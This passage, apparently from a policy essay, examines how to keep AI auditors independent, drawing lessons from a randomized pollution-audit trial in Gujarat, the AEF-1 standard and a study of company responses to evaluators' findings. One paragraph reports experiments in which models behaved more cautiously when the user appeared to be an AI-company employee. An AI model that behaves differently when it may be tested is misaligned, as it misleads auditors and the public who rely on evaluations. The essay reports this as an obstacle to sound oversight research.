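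Anthropic has a conflict of this kind with its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will test Anthropic's models from inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither exists yet. Accenture may well do rigorous work, but readers of a favourable report will have no easy way to tell whether it did.

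### The trial in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to reduce this bias comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required many polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a plant could buy a report for $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

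Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system for two years. They studied 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for the new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
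3. Engineering colleges, which did not compete with the auditors for this work, re-measured a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% were.

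| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |

Auditors in the old system had apparently invented pollution readings just under the limit, which look less suspicious than very low ones. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported higher pollution in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from the new system having better auditors.

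About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the reductions. These plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants at least once.

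The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. And if nobody re-measured the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

### What carries over to AI

The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them, who pays them and who checks their work. The improvement would probably be smaller in AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have skipped the measurements, whereas AI evaluators such as METR and SecureBio publish detailed accounts of their tests, so they have less room to improve. Their bias is more likely to affect what they choose to test and how they word their conclusions.

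The biggest difference is that pollution is cheap to re-measure. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel, sampling and laboratory work added about 26,000 rupees, or $520, to the cost of a proper audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited AI audit costs at least $300,000. The colleges also used the same equipment and standard procedures as the auditors. If a second team of AI auditors gets a different result, the cause may be its prompts, its graders or a change to the model rather than the first team's leniency.

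In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says that AI agents are very difficult to test repeatably. If the company being audited hasn't built the tools for such tests, an outside auditor may have to test small components one at a time and then judge whether the whole agent is probably safe.

An AI model may also behave differently with the second tester than with the first. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments in which the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Plants in Gujarat could likewise run their pollution controls harder on the day of a scheduled audit, which is one reason the unannounced visits were useful.

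A second team of auditors could still re-measure parts of an AI audit by rerunning a fixed test on a stored version of the model, rescoring a sample of the logs or repeating a reported attack. If the first auditor had skewed ten results and the second team checked a random 20% of all results, there would be an 89% chance that it checked at least one of the ten (1 − 0.8^10).

Copying the accuracy bonus would be riskier. Judgements such as whether the evidence supports a safety claim can often be checked only against another auditor's opinion. Auditors paid to agree with each other could earn the bonus by writing whatever they expected the other to write.

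### Who should pay, choose and check auditors

Proposals for AI mostly try to stop auditors' income from depending on whether the companies they audit are satisfied. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small organisations that could easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Governments could pay them, or developers could pay into a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle accreditation, funding and independence.

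Pooled funding does little good if the company still decides who receives the money. An outside body would also have to assign the auditors, as in Gujarat. Random assignment was easy there because 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Far fewer organisations can test an advanced model's knowledge of biological weapons, so a body that assigned AI auditors would often have few to choose from. It could still stop a company from dismissing an auditor over a report the company disliked.

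Cooling-off periods would stop people from auditing a company they had recently left, or from taking a job there soon after auditing it. This would reduce the temptation to please a past or future employer. But many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so a four-year ban on all of them would leave very few auditors. A more practical rule would apply the ban only to whoever leads the audit and signs its conclusions, and require everyone else on the audit to disclose their ties.

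Accreditation would help companies and regulators find competent auditors. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on the subject. But in Gujarat, auditors were certified and limited to three years per plant, and some were still dishonest. So even when certification shows that auditors are able to do the work, someone still has to check that they do it.

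In 2002, after the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. A similar board for AI could re-examine a sample of audits each year and investigate clean reports issued shortly before a serious incident. But American companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the original conflict of interest remains. Congress also did not require them to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of this. An AI board would be more effective if it also assigned the auditors.

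Government control would not guarantee independence. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Political pressure is another risk. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at a Commerce Department AI centre that is supposed to be independent were informally reporting to a White House office. A board with its own budget and fixed-term members would be harder for companies or politicians to influence.

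### The open letter and AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published its open letter on embedded evaluators on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter later had more than 200 signatories, according to *Governance* by Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum.

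AI Evaluator Forum sets out five minimum conditions:

1. **Independence:** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on their findings.
2. **Different viewpoints:** Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
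3. **Transparency:** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can talk directly to the company's board. The company can redact material only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
4. **Protection from retaliation:** Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding doesn't depend on flattering the company.
5. **Access:** Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

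Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the first condition, because Accenture is a major customer. The fourth condition may be the hardest to enforce, because a company that dislikes a report can let the contract run out instead of suing, and say that it wanted a fresh perspective.

The letter cites AEF-1, a standard the Forum published in December 2025, as a more detailed example of such terms. Evaluators can fill in its checklist and publish it with their results. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have adopted the standard. SecureBio, which helped write it, lists the ways it tries to comply, such as testing versions as close as possible to the product customers will get.

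Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors, but not jobs they have recently left or hope to get. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* considers interests from the previous 48 months relevant. Bak-Coleman found that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No".

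Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its assessor but does not expressly bar the company's rivals from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter. When they write medical guidelines, panel members with ties to a competing drug's maker can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

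These criticisms of the checklist are convincing, and the Forum could fix most of the gaps by adding a few questions. Bak-Coleman also warns that evaluators may soften a report because they want the company to invite them back, a problem that would be harder to fix.

### Shared networks and dependence on access

Even a perfect checklist covers only individuals, and some critics are more worried about the field as a whole. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The essay compares this to oil companies' investors paying for an organisation that inspects oil companies. It also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the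 assessment materially less.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of these employees. Gyges notes that accountants would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

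Defenders reply that expertise is scarce and that finance has the same revolving door, since people who understand banks have often worked at one. They would rather judge evaluators by their decisions than by their friends. METR's record partly supports them, because it publicly concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim about catastrophic risk. But outsiders can judge only the decisions that evaluators publish. METR admitted that good relations with companies had affected the design of its pilot with four of them, and personal integrity cannot remove its dependence on those relations. Funding some capable evaluators from outside this network would be a better remedy than excluding everyone inside it.

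The Illinois law will only partly reduce auditors' fear of losing access, because developers will still choose their auditor and can replace a difficult one.

Auditors who work inside a company may befriend its staff as well as depend on it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors enjoy staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

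In *Send Them In*, Leicht argues instead that government needs outsiders permanently inside AI companies, because many of the worst risks come from internal decisions such as how to set up a training run. Both arguments seem right, so the practical question is how to limit the capture. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly and clear procedures for escalating serious concerns. Evaluators could also rotate their staff, although each new person would need time to learn the company's systems.

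### Too few auditors

Rotating auditors and assigning them at random both require more auditors than the field has. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because the team cannot audit work that none of its members understands. By that standard, a small nonprofit cannot audit a company with thousands of employees.

The standard is probably too strict for a narrow audit. An auditor doesn't need to know how to design a chip to check whether customers get the version that the company tested. The standard is more reasonable for an audit of the whole company, and a good argument for dividing the work among several specialist organisations. Assured funding would also help, because few people will train for a career that depends on one company's goodwill.

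### Do audits lend credibility without constraining anyone?

*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Some campaigners against the development of superintelligence go further and say that evaluations do harm. They argue that finding a dangerous capability is useful only if something then stops the company from releasing the model, and that mostly nothing does. Meanwhile, they say, the company can point to its outside evaluators as a sign of responsibility. They also object that outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe.

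Evaluators and their supporters reply that regulation develops gradually. Legislators can more easily require a test that already exists, and evaluators' work has helped to shape several of the AI laws now in force. They also compare AI with medicine, where the United States regulated drugs for decades before it required manufacturers, in 1962, to prove that their products worked.

The reply answers the claim that evaluations are useless better than it answers the point about the burden of proof. Tests can rarely show that a model is safe, so a company should not be able to proceed just because they found no problems. One solution is for the company to write out why it thinks the model is safe and for the auditor to look for flaws in the argument. METR reviewed Anthropic's report in this way, though nothing obliged Anthropic to change its plans.

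Even legally required audits can achieve little if their scope is wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The article warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

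Current audits lean towards catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control. The Illinois audits will cover frameworks for catastrophic risk, which leaves out most discrimination, privacy violations and bad advice. Supporters of this focus can argue that scarce auditors should first examine the harms that would be worst and hardest to reverse. Some evaluators study everyday harms. Transluce, for example, has studied how chatbots behave towards people with mental health problems. But far more people will ask a chatbot for advice than will ever try to build a weapon, and the chatbot could harm many of them even if its company passed every catastrophic-risk audit.

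### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

The largest attempt to answer this is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They divided the reports into 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, then narrowed these down:

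| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about a named model or developer that might be a safety hazard by developers' own published frameworks | 211 |
| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without an adequate public response from the company | 154 |

To count as adequate, a response had to be a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly connect it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) received an adequate response. The researchers found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case.

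Companies may have acted on some of the other 86% of findings. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found the problem. Lawyers may prefer this, because crediting the finding means admitting the flaw. If companies had acted on 100 of the 179 findings but publicly credited the evaluators for only 25, the study would have produced the same 86%. The coding also required judgement, since people can disagree about whether a safeguard is proportionate to a risk.

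Some of the 25 may also not show that the evaluation made a difference, because a company might have planned a change anyway and credited an evaluator out of politeness. Duflo and colleagues could measure the effect of better audits because they had a randomly chosen comparison group and measured the pollution itself, while the Belfer Center's researchers had only what companies chose to publish. The Belfer Center's result is strong evidence that the public cannot see companies responding to most serious findings, but much weaker evidence about how often companies respond.

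Nobody can check a fix they cannot see, which is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on outside evaluation. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems, verifying the fixes and following up. Such a rule might give a company 30 days to accept or dispute a serious finding, then have the evaluator repeat the test after the fix. If the company kept a public log of these exchanges, with dangerous details removed, researchers could tell which problems it had fixed quietly and which it had ignored.
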